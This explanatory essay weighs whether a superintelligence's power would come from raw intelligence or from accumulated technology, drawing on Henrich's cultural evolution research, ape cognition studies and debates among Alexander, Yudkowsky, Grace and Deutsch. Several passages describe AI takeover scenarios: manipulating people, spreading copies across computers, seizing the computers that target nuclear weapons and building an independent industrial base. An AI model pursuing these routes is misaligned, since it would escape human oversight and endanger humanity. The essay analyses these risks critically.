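# Accumulated technology versus raw intelligence: could a superintelligence skip the development that took humans millennia?

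## What does the comparison with tigers claim?

A superintelligence is an agent that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of thinking. As of December 2026, nobody has built one. People who worry that one could escape human control or wipe out humanity have to explain how a computer program could gain that much power, and many start by comparing humans with other animals. Humans are weaker than tigers and slower than lions, yet they keep both in zoos. The usual explanation is that humans are smarter. If that is right, something much smarter than humans might gain similar power over them.

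The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the standard wording in its introductory page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*: "humans control tigers not because we are stronger, but because we are smarter". Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, made the same comparison in a 2025 radio interview, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, and added that lions do not even understand how a rifle works. The first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, is called "Humanity's Special Power", a title also used in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*.

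Critics of the comparison object that a person alone needs a gun to beat a tiger. Developing the gun took thousands of years of mining, smelting, chemistry and failed designs, and the person firing it did almost none of that work.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the comparison with lions in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). A tiger may be a little bigger and stronger than a lion, he writes, but enough lions could probably overpower the tigers. Humans use methods that lions can neither counter nor understand, and a mind as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a "village idiot" might have the same kind of advantage over humanity. Alexander also raises an objection. Human civilisation is dangerous to lions, but a pack of lions would tear apart a single human who had no raw materials to build anything from, so he asks why a single superintelligence should do better.

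He answers that a superintelligence would have what the lone human lacks, the whole of human civilisation to work with. It could persuade and manipulate people. It could also spread copies of itself across the world's computers, gain control of the ones that target nuclear weapons, and bargain for enough resources to set up its own industrial base, which would put humans back in the position of the lions. He offers Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, as a lower bound on what a clever programmer can do with an internet connection. Nakamoto turned a design posted to a forum into a fortune of billions.

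Alexander concedes a good deal in this reply. The original argument was that intelligence leads to dominance. He argues that intelligence combined with a working civilisation leads to dominance, and the last step of his argument, the private industrial base, requires more than access to what humans already have.

### Terms

Part of the problem is the word "intelligence", which is often defined as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), points out that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Because the definition includes power, "the smarter side wins" is true whatever happens, and it doesn't help predict what a clever newcomer without resources could do.

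Raw intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and plan, considered apart from any knowledge or tools already possessed. The essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes its general form as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected them for it. Accumulated technology is the stock of tools, know-how, institutions and infrastructure built up over generations. It includes the rifle, the ammunition factory and the gunsmith's training. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of artifacts. They note that human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably.

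Bootstrapping means using the tools you have to make better ones, then repeating the process. A smith with a crude furnace can make better hammers and tongs, then use them to build a better furnace.

Writers also differ in how intelligent an agent they have in mind, and they don't always notice. Alexander's superintelligence is far more intelligent than Einstein. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), researcher Katja Grace's long list of objections to the standard case for AI risk, mostly discusses systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. An objection can hold for the systems Grace discusses but have little force when applied to Alexander's superintelligence.

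### Three claims that writers run together

"It would dominate us because it is smarter" can mean any of the following:

- (a) Rebuilding: a smart enough agent could recreate technology from nothing.
- (b) Inheritance: it could take over the stock that already exists and use it better than people do.
- (c) Overtaking: it could go far beyond the stock, to new science, weapons and industry, within months or years.

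The unarmed human facing a tiger shows that one agent of human intelligence can't rebuild technology in very little time. Humans as a species, however, did start from nothing. Yudkowsky stresses this in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where he works. He objects that people call intelligence no match for a gun "as if guns had grown on trees". Early humans had no claws and no metal, and it took very many people and generations to get from there to the gun. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who gives much of the credit to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge passed on and improved over generations until no individual could have invented it alone.

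A human who is given a rifle and shown how to use it would beat the tiger, even without being able to smelt iron. This person has inherited technology they could not rebuild, which is the ordinary human condition. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, recalls a documentary in which an orangutan skilfully paddled a canoe it could never have invented. He says people are in the same position with most of what they own, as if they had taken over the technology of aliens who mysteriously vanished. Raw intelligence still matters in this example, because a tiger could not use the rifle.

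Surpassing existing technology does not require rebuilding it either. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went well past existing weapons in a few years, drawing on steel, electricity, universities and an enormous workforce. Any one of them, left in a forest without tools, would have been about as helpless as anyone else.

Grace uses the same project to argue that an agent could inherit existing technology without overtaking everyone else. The project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. If "several" means three, it took 300,000 person-years, and an agent that did the work of two people would need 150,000 years to repeat it alone. Grace argues that such an agent would get a larger share of the technology that anyone can already buy, rather than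 technology twice as good as everyone else's.

The calculation depends heavily on there being only one agent. Fifty thousand copies of it would equal the project's whole workforce, and Grace accepts that AI systems that are together more capable than a large number of people could make great progress. Person-years are also a crude unit for a project in which much of the labour went into building and running factories, because we can't tell from the total how much of that labour more thinking would have saved.

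Few people who worry about AI need the rebuilding claim to be true, since an AI would start with access to existing technology. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) a powerful AI with every interface available to a human working remotely. It can use the internet, order materials, and direct people and experiments. Yudkowsky makes about the strongest version of the overtaking claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He writes that a mind with high enough cognitive powers and any medium-bandwidth channel to the world would not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". But the AI in his example starts with an internet connection and other people's laboratories, and becomes independent of them only later.

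Critics sometimes refute the claim that a superintelligence could rebuild human technology from scratch, then treat this as evidence that it would also achieve little with existing technology. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, wrote in 2017 that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". He added that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably develop no greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human. The jungle example concerns rebuilding technology, while the second claim concerns an agent that already has access to it and so needs separate evidence. Chollet argues for the second claim by noting that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional control over their circumstances. In MIRI's line-by-line *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers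 that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the careers of the cleverest are weak evidence about a mind with a hundred times von Neumann's brain, running a million times faster.

### Warning time and defences

Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe requires a view on how much warning people would get and what they could do with it. Alexander uses a made-up intelligence scale, on which computers gain two points a year, to show how much the warning could vary. If the average human scores 100 and Einstein 200, some people can still outthink computers for fifty years after computers match the average human. If the scores are 98 and 100, that period lasts one year.

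He makes a related point about exponential growth, in answer to the quip that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Suppose Mars can hold 10 billion people, a hundred colonists land, and their number doubles every twenty years. If they decide to act only when the planet is three-quarters full, they will wait about 523 years and then have about eight left. (Alexander gives 458 years and six, but his inputs do not produce those figures.)

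The intelligence scale measures how long machines take to become clever, but not how long they would then take to acquire new technology. The three claims imply different answers to that second question.

If a superintelligence could skip the development that took humans millennia, it might build new weapons and industry within months of appearing, with few visible stages in between. Yudkowsky concludes that people would have to get the system's goals right on the "first critical try", because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. Guarding power stations and chip factories would offer little protection, because the system could soon do without them.

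If a superintelligence could inherit human technology but not quickly overtake it, it would still need those power stations and factories, and the people who run them. Computer security would then matter a great deal, as would limits on what AI systems may own, buy or command. Grace notes that the power a person draws from society varies enormously with whether others employ them, pay them or listen to them, and that humans may choose not to grant AI systems much of this. Jebari and Lundborg expect a prolonged transition rather than an explosive one, because techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They seem to mean that machines would pass people gradually across a wide range, rather than passing everyone at about the same time. They recommend working on ways to control AI rather than on strategies that assume control is impossible.

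Slower technological progress would not by itself make people safe. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky distinguishes an AI takeover that uses overpowering new inventions from one that needs none, and he takes both seriously.

### What each side would have to show

For inheritance, the worried side has to show that an AI could acquire the parts of the stock that nobody has fully written down, as well as the parts on the internet, and that it could use them against people who have the same stock and AI tools of their own. Outdoing the best individual human would not be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Alexander was adapting, lists "superpowers" that would help an AI take control, including hacking, social manipulation, technology research and bootstrapping its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*,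 a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

The claim of overtaking needs more support, because its defenders have to trace a path from present tools to the new ones, say which steps better thinking would shorten, and estimate how long the others would take. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a sceptical blog essay, argues that authors often assert that advanced AI would lead to catastrophe without giving much detail, and just point to self-replicating nanotechnology or to an AI that repeatedly improves itself.

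Sceptics cannot rely solely on the thousands of years humans took to develop technology, because human limits contributed to the delay. Human brains cannot hold everything the species knows, and each child has to start learning from scratch. A sceptic has to show that much of the delay came from physical constraints, such as the time needed for obtaining ore, building furnaces and running experiments, and that a faster and better-informed mind would have faced the same delay. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky objects to the jump from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows things down a lot". He also asks why a more powerful intelligence couldn't go through the sequence much faster, even if each technology only opens the way to the next.

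Answering him requires an estimate of the minimum time each step would take, however good the thinking is. The closest thing to such an estimate in that exchange is Yudkowsky's own guess that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, and had computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress in AI might speed up by a factor of only 50. His guess is about software, where the experiments run on computers, so it does not carry over to steel or medicines.

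## Did humans come to dominate through intelligence or through accumulated knowledge?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans came to dominate mainly through cumulative culture, whereas the comparison with tigers credits intelligence. In his account, individual humans are not clever enough to work out for themselves how to live off the land, so they copy inherited skills that most of them do not understand. If he is right, human success is weaker evidence than it looks about what a very clever newcomer could do.

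### Stranded explorers

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from European explorers who starved in places where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships into the Canadian Arctic, with provisions for about three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died. Inuit living in the same region hunted seals at breathing holes in the ice, sewed clothes from caribou skin and built snow houses, but the crews had none of these skills.

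Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860–61 and ran out of food on the way back. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later gathered nardoo themselves but seem to have skipped steps in preparing it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Wills wrote in his diary that he was growing weaker while eating plenty of it. Burke and Wills both died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

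In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich used bitter cassava, a South American root that contains cyanide, to explain to Patel how people could arrive at the right recipe without knowing about enzymes or vitamins. Rinsing the root improves its taste but leaves enough poison to accumulate slowly in anyone who eats it. South American populations developed a much longer process that removes the danger. When the plant reached Africa without the process, people ate it badly prepared and fell ill. Henrich suggests that some households happened to process cassava more thoroughly and so raised more healthy children. Neighbours tend to copy successful households in many ways, including their recipes. He thinks a large benefit can spread quickly this way, while a small one might take a thousand years.

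Henrich also described a study of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who make their own bows. The Hadza understood some of the mechanics from using the bows, but not why the compression of the wood matters, and they had never tried other materials. Henrich thinks this conservatism is sensible, because almost any change to a good tool makes it worse. Some new variants come from mistakes in copying.

Henrich extends the argument to whole populations. Neanderthals had larger brains than the modern humans who replaced them, so he suggests modern humans may have been worse at solving problems individually but better connected. This is speculative, since brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence and Henrich admits nobody knows what gave modern humans their advantage. His Arctic example is better, because both sides belonged to the same species. The Inuit spread from Alaska to Greenland with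 bows, dog sleds and whaling boats, and displaced the Dorset people, who had no bows. Henrich thinks the Dorset had probably once had better technology, and lost it as contact between their groups declined.

### Toddlers and apes

Comparing groups of humans can't show what separates humans from other animals. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children too young to have had any schooling. Ten of the sixteen tasks were about physical things, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, including one in which the experimenter demonstrated a simple but not obvious solution to a problem and the child or ape then tried to solve it.

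The children were far ahead of the apes only on the social tasks. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

| Trials answered correctly | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
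| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Other three tasks on cause and effect (average) | 80% | 63% | 61% |

The tie on physical tasks is less solid than it appears in the first row. The chimpanzees did far better on the stick task, which had one trial per participant. On the other nine physical tasks, the children average about 73% and the chimpanzees about 68%. The social gap is still much larger, but the children's lead on the other causal tasks is consistent with a possibility that Herrmann and colleagues accept, that the distinctive human ability might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

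The physical tasks may also be unable to detect differences in reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well. Perhaps all these animals reason about objects equally well. But if the tasks are too coarse, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is only weak evidence that their reasoning is similar.

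Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. An adult engineer is much better than a chimpanzee at physical reasoning, but these tests can't show how much of that advantage comes from a maturing brain and how much from twenty years of learning from other people.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

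Herrmann's results suggest that humans are unusually good at copying. For Henrich's theory to hold, copying must also improve tools that their makers don't understand. Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this in Lille in an experiment published in 2019.

Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of twelve positions. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub, because closer weights made it easier to spin, and on their balance, because an off-balance wheel could get a better start. The students worked in chains of five, with five tries each, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two settings and speeds. They then took a ten-question test on which of two wheels would be faster.

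Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, closing more than two-thirds of the gap to the maximum of about 154. The average test score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth.

In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, which made no clear difference to speed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. People who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying settings that would have shown them how the other factor worked.

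Even in this experiment, participants concentrated on sensible settings rather than searching blindly, and Derex and colleagues think this sped up the improvement. Four weights with twelve positions each allow 20,736 settings, and a chain had only 25 tries. People can have useful intuitions about a wheel even if they do badly on a test about it.

A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak then questioned the test, because every question offered "no difference" as an answer and that answer was always wrong. The team explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that participants who expected the three answers to be equally common could have lost about a third of the marks. The team built its own wheel, wrote new tests without the "no difference" option and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

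Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants, and wheel speed rose again. Speed was unrelated to scores on the multiple-choice test, but it was related to the quality of participants' written theories, which improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare them. They also doubt that students adjusting a wheel through a computer can tell us much about Stone Age toolmakers.

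So the wheel is poor evidence that technology improves even when understanding does not. The experiments do fit a weaker claim, that people can build a nearly optimal wheel before most of them can correctly explain why it works. That claim is enough for Henrich's argument about recipes, which work because of chemistry that nobody could observe.

Other experiments suggest a larger role for reasoning. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, participants made baskets and improved them, which the paper attributes partly to reasoning about cause and effect. It suggests that someone who found a simple discarded tool could work out how to make another, but that this is implausible when it's hard to tell from the finished object how it was made. *The elephant in the room*, by Osiurak and Reynaud, argues that researchers have focused on teaching and imitation and neglected people's ability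 to reason about physical things.

### A model in which brains and culture drive each other

Learning from others is so useful that it is odd only humans rely on it so heavily. Henrich described the difficulty to Patel as a start-up problem. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal whose neighbours know very little does better to use its brain for solving problems alone. But then the group never builds up knowledge worth copying.

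Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated how a species might get past this point. Henrich was one of the four authors. Each simulated individual has a brain of size *b* and an amount of useful knowledge *a*, which cannot exceed *b*. The risk of dying before reproducing is

*b*²/10,000 × e^(−*λa*/*b*)

The first part of the model is the risk of death from having a larger brain. A brain of size 50 with no knowledge in it carries a 25% risk, and an empty brain of size 100 is always fatal. The second part is how knowledge lowers this risk, and *λ* measures how much it does so in a given environment. If *λ* is 2, completely filling the brain of size 50 with knowledge cuts the risk from 25% to 3.4%.

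Individuals can acquire knowledge in two ways:

- Learning alone yields *ζb* on average, where *ζ* is the efficiency of solitary learning. A bigger brain therefore discovers more.
- Learning from someone else yields *τ* times what that person knows, on average. Here *τ* is the fidelity of copying, and a value of 1 means that nothing gets lost on average.

Each individual first learns alone or from its parent. It may then get a second round of learning, in which a social learner can seek out more knowledgeable members of the parent's generation. The results of learning alone and of copying both vary by chance, so a learner occasionally ends up knowing more than the individual it copied. Brain size and the tendencies to learn in these ways pass to offspring with small mutations, and natural selection acts on them.

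In this model, a larger brain is a burden to an individual who learns by copying until someone nearby has more knowledge to copy. For example, a parent might have a brain of size 50, filled with knowledge, and a child born with a brain of size 60. If the child copies all 50 units and learns nothing more, its risk of death is about 6.8%, twice the parent's. For a solitary learner, a larger brain immediately helps it discover more.

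Once there is enough knowledge, the process can reinforce itself. Groups with more knowledge can support more members, and larger groups produce more lucky improvements and give young learners better individuals to copy. As knowledge grows, the benefits of larger brains outweigh their drawbacks, and those brains can hold still more knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues started the simulation with 50 groups of ten and ran it for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

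Under most conditions the take-off never happened, and the population kept relying mainly on solitary learning. When the simulation started with solitary learners, which is more realistic, cumulative culture needed copying fidelity close to 100%. When it started with social learners, fidelity above about 85% was enough under a wide range of conditions. Because copying losses compound, 50 units of knowledge shrink to about 22 after five generations at 85% fidelity if there are no lucky improvements.

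The take-off also required an environment that rewarded knowledge, and ancestors who were already fairly good at learning alone, because their discoveries gave the first copiers something to copy. But if solitary learning was too efficient, social learning had trouble getting established.

In this model, intelligence and culture each increase the other, so it makes little sense to credit human success to just one of them. The model can't show that this happened, because it assumes that brains store useful knowledge and that knowledge aids survival. It does produce some realistic patterns. Brain size and group size correlate at 0.72 among its social learners, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) presents a separate simulation in which this kind of runaway growth is also plausible.

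In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) write that the roughly 56 billion neurons human ancestors gained over about two million years were "for" learning from others and teaching them, not for solving problems individually. This claim goes further than their simulation, in which a bigger brain always makes its owner better at learning alone too, whatever caused the brain to grow.

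### Critics of Henrich

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a much larger role. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that humans evolved to live by outwitting other organisms. Plants and animals need many generations to evolve a new defence, while people can invent a trap, a poison or a way of cooking within a lifetime. Pinker also gives culture a role. He thinks reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, since a good idea is worth more to someone who can share it or trade it for a favour.

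Henrich and Muthukrishna quote Pinker's earlier description of an inventor who "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". They object that different people often invent the same thing independently, as with calculus and the telephone. This suggests that the ingredients were already circulating and that no particular genius was essential. The objection works against the idea of the irreplaceable genius, but somebody still had to combine the ingredients, which no ape did.

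Ellen Clarke and Cecilia Heyes are friendlier critics. *The Swashbuckling Anthropologist*, their 2017 review of Henrich's book, accepts the general view that cumulative culture made humans successful, but criticizes Henrich for being vague about the mental processes involved and about what gets selected when culture evolves. It also raises the possibility that people acquire their methods of cultural learning from their culture rather than being born with them. A child might learn to imitate somewhat as it later learns to read. If so, part of the gap that Herrmann found between toddlers and apes comes from the toddlers' two and a half years of human upbringing.

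The longest-running dispute concerns Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeological finds suggest that their ancestors once made bone tools and caught fish but later stopped.

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich proposed that the population was too small to maintain its skills. Suppose that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies usually fall short by some amount *α*, but they vary with a spread *β*, so a few turn out better than the original. With *N* learners, average skill changes each generation by

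−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill therefore grows only if *N* is larger than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). A skill that is fairly easy to copy, with an *α*/*β* of 7, needs about 616 people, while one with an *α*/*β* of 9 needs about 4,550. A population that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours can fall below the threshold for its hardest skills and gradually lose them, even though its members are as clever as before.

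Krist Vaesen and colleagues reject this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that such models depend on doubtful assumptions, including that learners copy the best performer, and that data on hunter-gatherers do not show a reliable link between population size and the complexity of tools. There are also other possible explanations for Tasmania. For example, people may have stopped fishing because other food was easier to get, and then stopped making the equipment.

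Henrich and several colleagues defended the population argument in a reply the same year. Henrich and Muthukrishna have since cited a study of US patents between 1880 and 1940, in which more populous counties produced more innovations per person. The study is decent evidence about industrial America, but it doesn't show why Tasmanians gave up bone tools.

Neither explanation requires the Tasmanians to have become less intelligent. If Henrich is right, a society can lose technology simply because too few people practise it. If Vaesen is right, the loss needs another explanation, but the explorers still show how much people depend on local knowledge.

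### The 50,000-year head start

When Patel raised the case of the explorers in *AI 2027* in April 2025, Scott Alexander called the comparison unfair because Aboriginal Australians had had perhaps 50,000 years to learn which plants were safe, while the Europeans had just arrived. He proposed a different test, in which a team of ethnobotanists (scientists who study how people use plants) would go to Australia with the best modern equipment and work out what is safe to eat. He expects them to finish in far less than 50,000 years.

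He said that a superintelligence would also start far behind but could catch up quickly. He expects it to learn more from the same amount of observation and to take successive steps of thought faster within one mind. It could also divide the work among many copies.

Alexander is right that the explorers are a poor test of intelligence. Burke and Wills were presumably about as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but had less local knowledge. Comparing the two groups can show that knowledge matters a great deal, but not that extra intelligence would matter little.

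The ethnobotanist example has a similar problem as a test. Ethnobotanists aren't smarter than the people who first learned about the plants, but they would learn faster because they have chemistry, laboratory equipment and written records, all of which are accumulated technology. The example makes it plausible that general scientific knowledge lets people acquire local knowledge much faster. That supports Alexander's case for an AI that inherits modern science, but it is little evidence of how much raw intelligence would add.

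The figure of 50,000 years also makes the possible speed-up look better supported than it is. Botanists would be a thousand times faster if they needed 50 years, but only ten times faster if they needed 5,000. Aboriginal Australians also did not spend all 50,000 years working out how to use plants. The first people to reach the continent had no local knowledge and had to find enough food quickly or die, so they probably learned the basics in a small part of that time. Nobody knows how long the harder recipes took.

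Alexander said he didn't see what people were asking a superintelligence to do that was comparable to competing against a 50,000-year head start. Patel answered that they were asking it to advance civilisation enormously within a few years, perhaps as far as a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that would collect much of its energy. He thought human civilisation would have needed centuries to get there. The botanists know that safe plants exist and can test each one today, whereas someone designing a Dyson sphere has no existing example to study and would first need industries that nobody has built. Alexander replied that a superintelligence would still get there faster than unassisted people of average intelligence, which seems likely but leaves open whether it would take five years or five hundred.

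He also pointed out that Europeans failed at living in the Australian desert but succeeded at building an industrial civilisation, though he granted that they did this partly by collecting and building on many pieces of inherited knowledge. Intelligence may help more in some tasks than in others, and surviving in an unfamiliar desert with no time to experiment is close to the worst case for it.

### Intelligence as a necessary and a sufficient condition

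Some mental difference between humans and other animals was clearly necessary for human dominance. The chimpanzees in Herrmann's study had grown up around people who fed and cared for them, but solved only 10% of the problems after watching a demonstration.

Whether the missing ability counts as "intelligence" depends partly on how the word is defined. When Henrich plays down raw intelligence, he mostly means the ability to solve problems alone. If raw intelligence includes learning as well as reasoning and planning, it also includes learning from other people. On that definition, Henrich's own evidence suggests that humans pulled ahead because of a difference in raw intelligence, although a more specific one than the comparison with tigers implies.

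Human-level intelligence was not enough for one person, a ship's crew with a few years of food, or even a whole species to develop technology quickly. People with roughly modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Their intelligence was eventually enough for large populations over thousands of generations.

All of this evidence comes from explorers and Tasmanians, who had ordinary human intelligence, and from apes, who had less. Human societies differ mostly because of their accumulated knowledge, but chimpanzees have no comparable societies because they have less mental ability. Nobody has observed a mind as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, so the history of human evolution alone cannot show whether such a step could happen again.

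## Could AI be to humans what humans are to tigers?

If humans came to dominate other animals because they could accumulate knowledge, AI may have no comparable advantage to gain over humans, who already pass knowledge on. A smarter agent might do this better, but the big gain over tigers came from being able to do it at all. Someone can therefore accept that a mental difference made humans dominant and still doubt that a further difference would matter as much.

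### A threshold that can be crossed only once

The online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions generalising from a single case. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the forest to suit themselves. The smartest animal in an area does not usually control it. Humans do, so something more than slightly greater intelligence seems to separate them from other animals. One contributor thinks it is the ability to imitate reliably enough for knowledge to build up. On this view, AI can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because "you either accumulate culture (knowledge) or you don't".

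A simple calculation shows why it can seem that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and keeps a fixed share *r* of what it inherited. The stock then levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) units, which is two units for a species that keeps half and ten for one that keeps 90%. If nothing is lost, there is no ceiling, and a thousand generations produce a thousand units. When retention is close to 100%, slightly better copying therefore makes the ceiling much higher. Once nothing is lost, a species can accumulate knowledge faster only by discovering more in each generation or by having shorter generations.

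An AI that learned somewhat faster than people would join the existing civilisation rather than found a separate one, as humans did. It would speed up everyone's work, perhaps like a brilliant professor with many copies. People could also buy or imitate what it discovered, whereas chimpanzees could do almost nothing with human discoveries.

But the argument still leaves a difference in speed, which could be enough. Another contributor to the discussion imagines waking up for one day each month while everyone else carries on. The world would move about thirty times faster than the sleeper, who would probably feel overwhelmed after a few waking days. One group can also overpower another without a mental gap nearly as wide as the one between humans and tigers. The Inuit, for example, displaced the Dorset people even though both were on the same side of the threshold.

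Evolution also gives us reason to doubt that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. It mostly works in small steps, so the first species able to accumulate knowledge was probably only just able to do it. If Henrich is right, brains kept growing afterwards, but they didn't necessarily reach a limit. People still share ideas by speech, which is slow, and experts die without passing on much of what they know.

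### Could people understand anything an AI understands?

A tiger cannot understand how a rifle works. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that humans could ever be in the same position. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he argues that humans can explain anything that can be explained.

In *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues to Patel that a brain can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so differences in hardware come down to speed and memory. People can add both, starting with pencil and paper. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch rejects the possibility that some ideas would remain beyond human understanding no matter how much hardware people added. He thinks this amounts to saying that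 the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. He even guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron.

Several readers of the book object that nobody has unlimited memory, and that limited memory can limit what a person understands. With an endless notebook and endless time, someone could calculate an enormous number by following rules without knowing what the result meant. A defender answers that Deutsch distinguishes being able to run any program from being able to explain anything. That seems right, but then the claim that people can explain anything needs its own support. Deutsch's appeal to the world being explicable provides little, since a truth could have a good explanation that is too big for a human mind.

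Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could invent quantum computing. Deutsch said that almost all of them could learn to, because they lack the relevant culture rather than the hardware. Patel found this hard to reconcile with studies of identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of their upbringing might explain the correlation, but he didn't identify one.

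Even if Deutsch is right, the comparison with tigers could still hold in practice. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how a gas's pressure affects its temperature. This person has a modern brain and would need only some lessons to understand the design, but people facing an unfamiliar weapon rarely have time to learn how it works. Deutsch's claim implies that humans could eventually catch up with a faster mind if they had enough time and the brain enhancements, which nobody had built by December 2026.

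### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed humans. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

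The threshold argument and Deutsch's argument are mainly about quality, and neither gives a reason to think humans are close to the maximum in speed or numbers. Contributors to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* list several advantages AI has or might have over human learners, and Patel put a similar list to Henrich in their 2025 interview.

| | Human learners | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Making another expert | 20 to 30 years of upbringing and training | Copying files, perhaps in minutes |
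| Passing on a skill | Speech, writing and practice, with losses | An exact copy of the system that has the skill |
| Keeping knowledge | Experts age and die | Saved copies do not age |
| Breadth | Usually one or two specialities | Reading from every field in one system |
| Size of the mind | Limited by the skull and by food | Limited by computers and electricity |
| Records of past attempts | Partial and unreliable memory | Complete records, if someone keeps them |
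| Data efficiency | A child learns to talk from comparatively few words | Language models have needed thousands of times more text |

Humans currently learn more from each observation than AI does (last row). That could change, since there is no evidence that the human brain learns as much as possible from each observation, but an AI could have all the other advantages even if it doesn't.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that combines Henrich's ideas with research on how AI improves with scale, argues that data fundamentally limits intelligence in both brains and machines. This applies especially to copies of an AI, because a thousand copies that read the same library end up knowing roughly what one of them knows. To get further, they have to think through the implications of what they've read or collect new data. People who already share all their knowledge would have the same problem.

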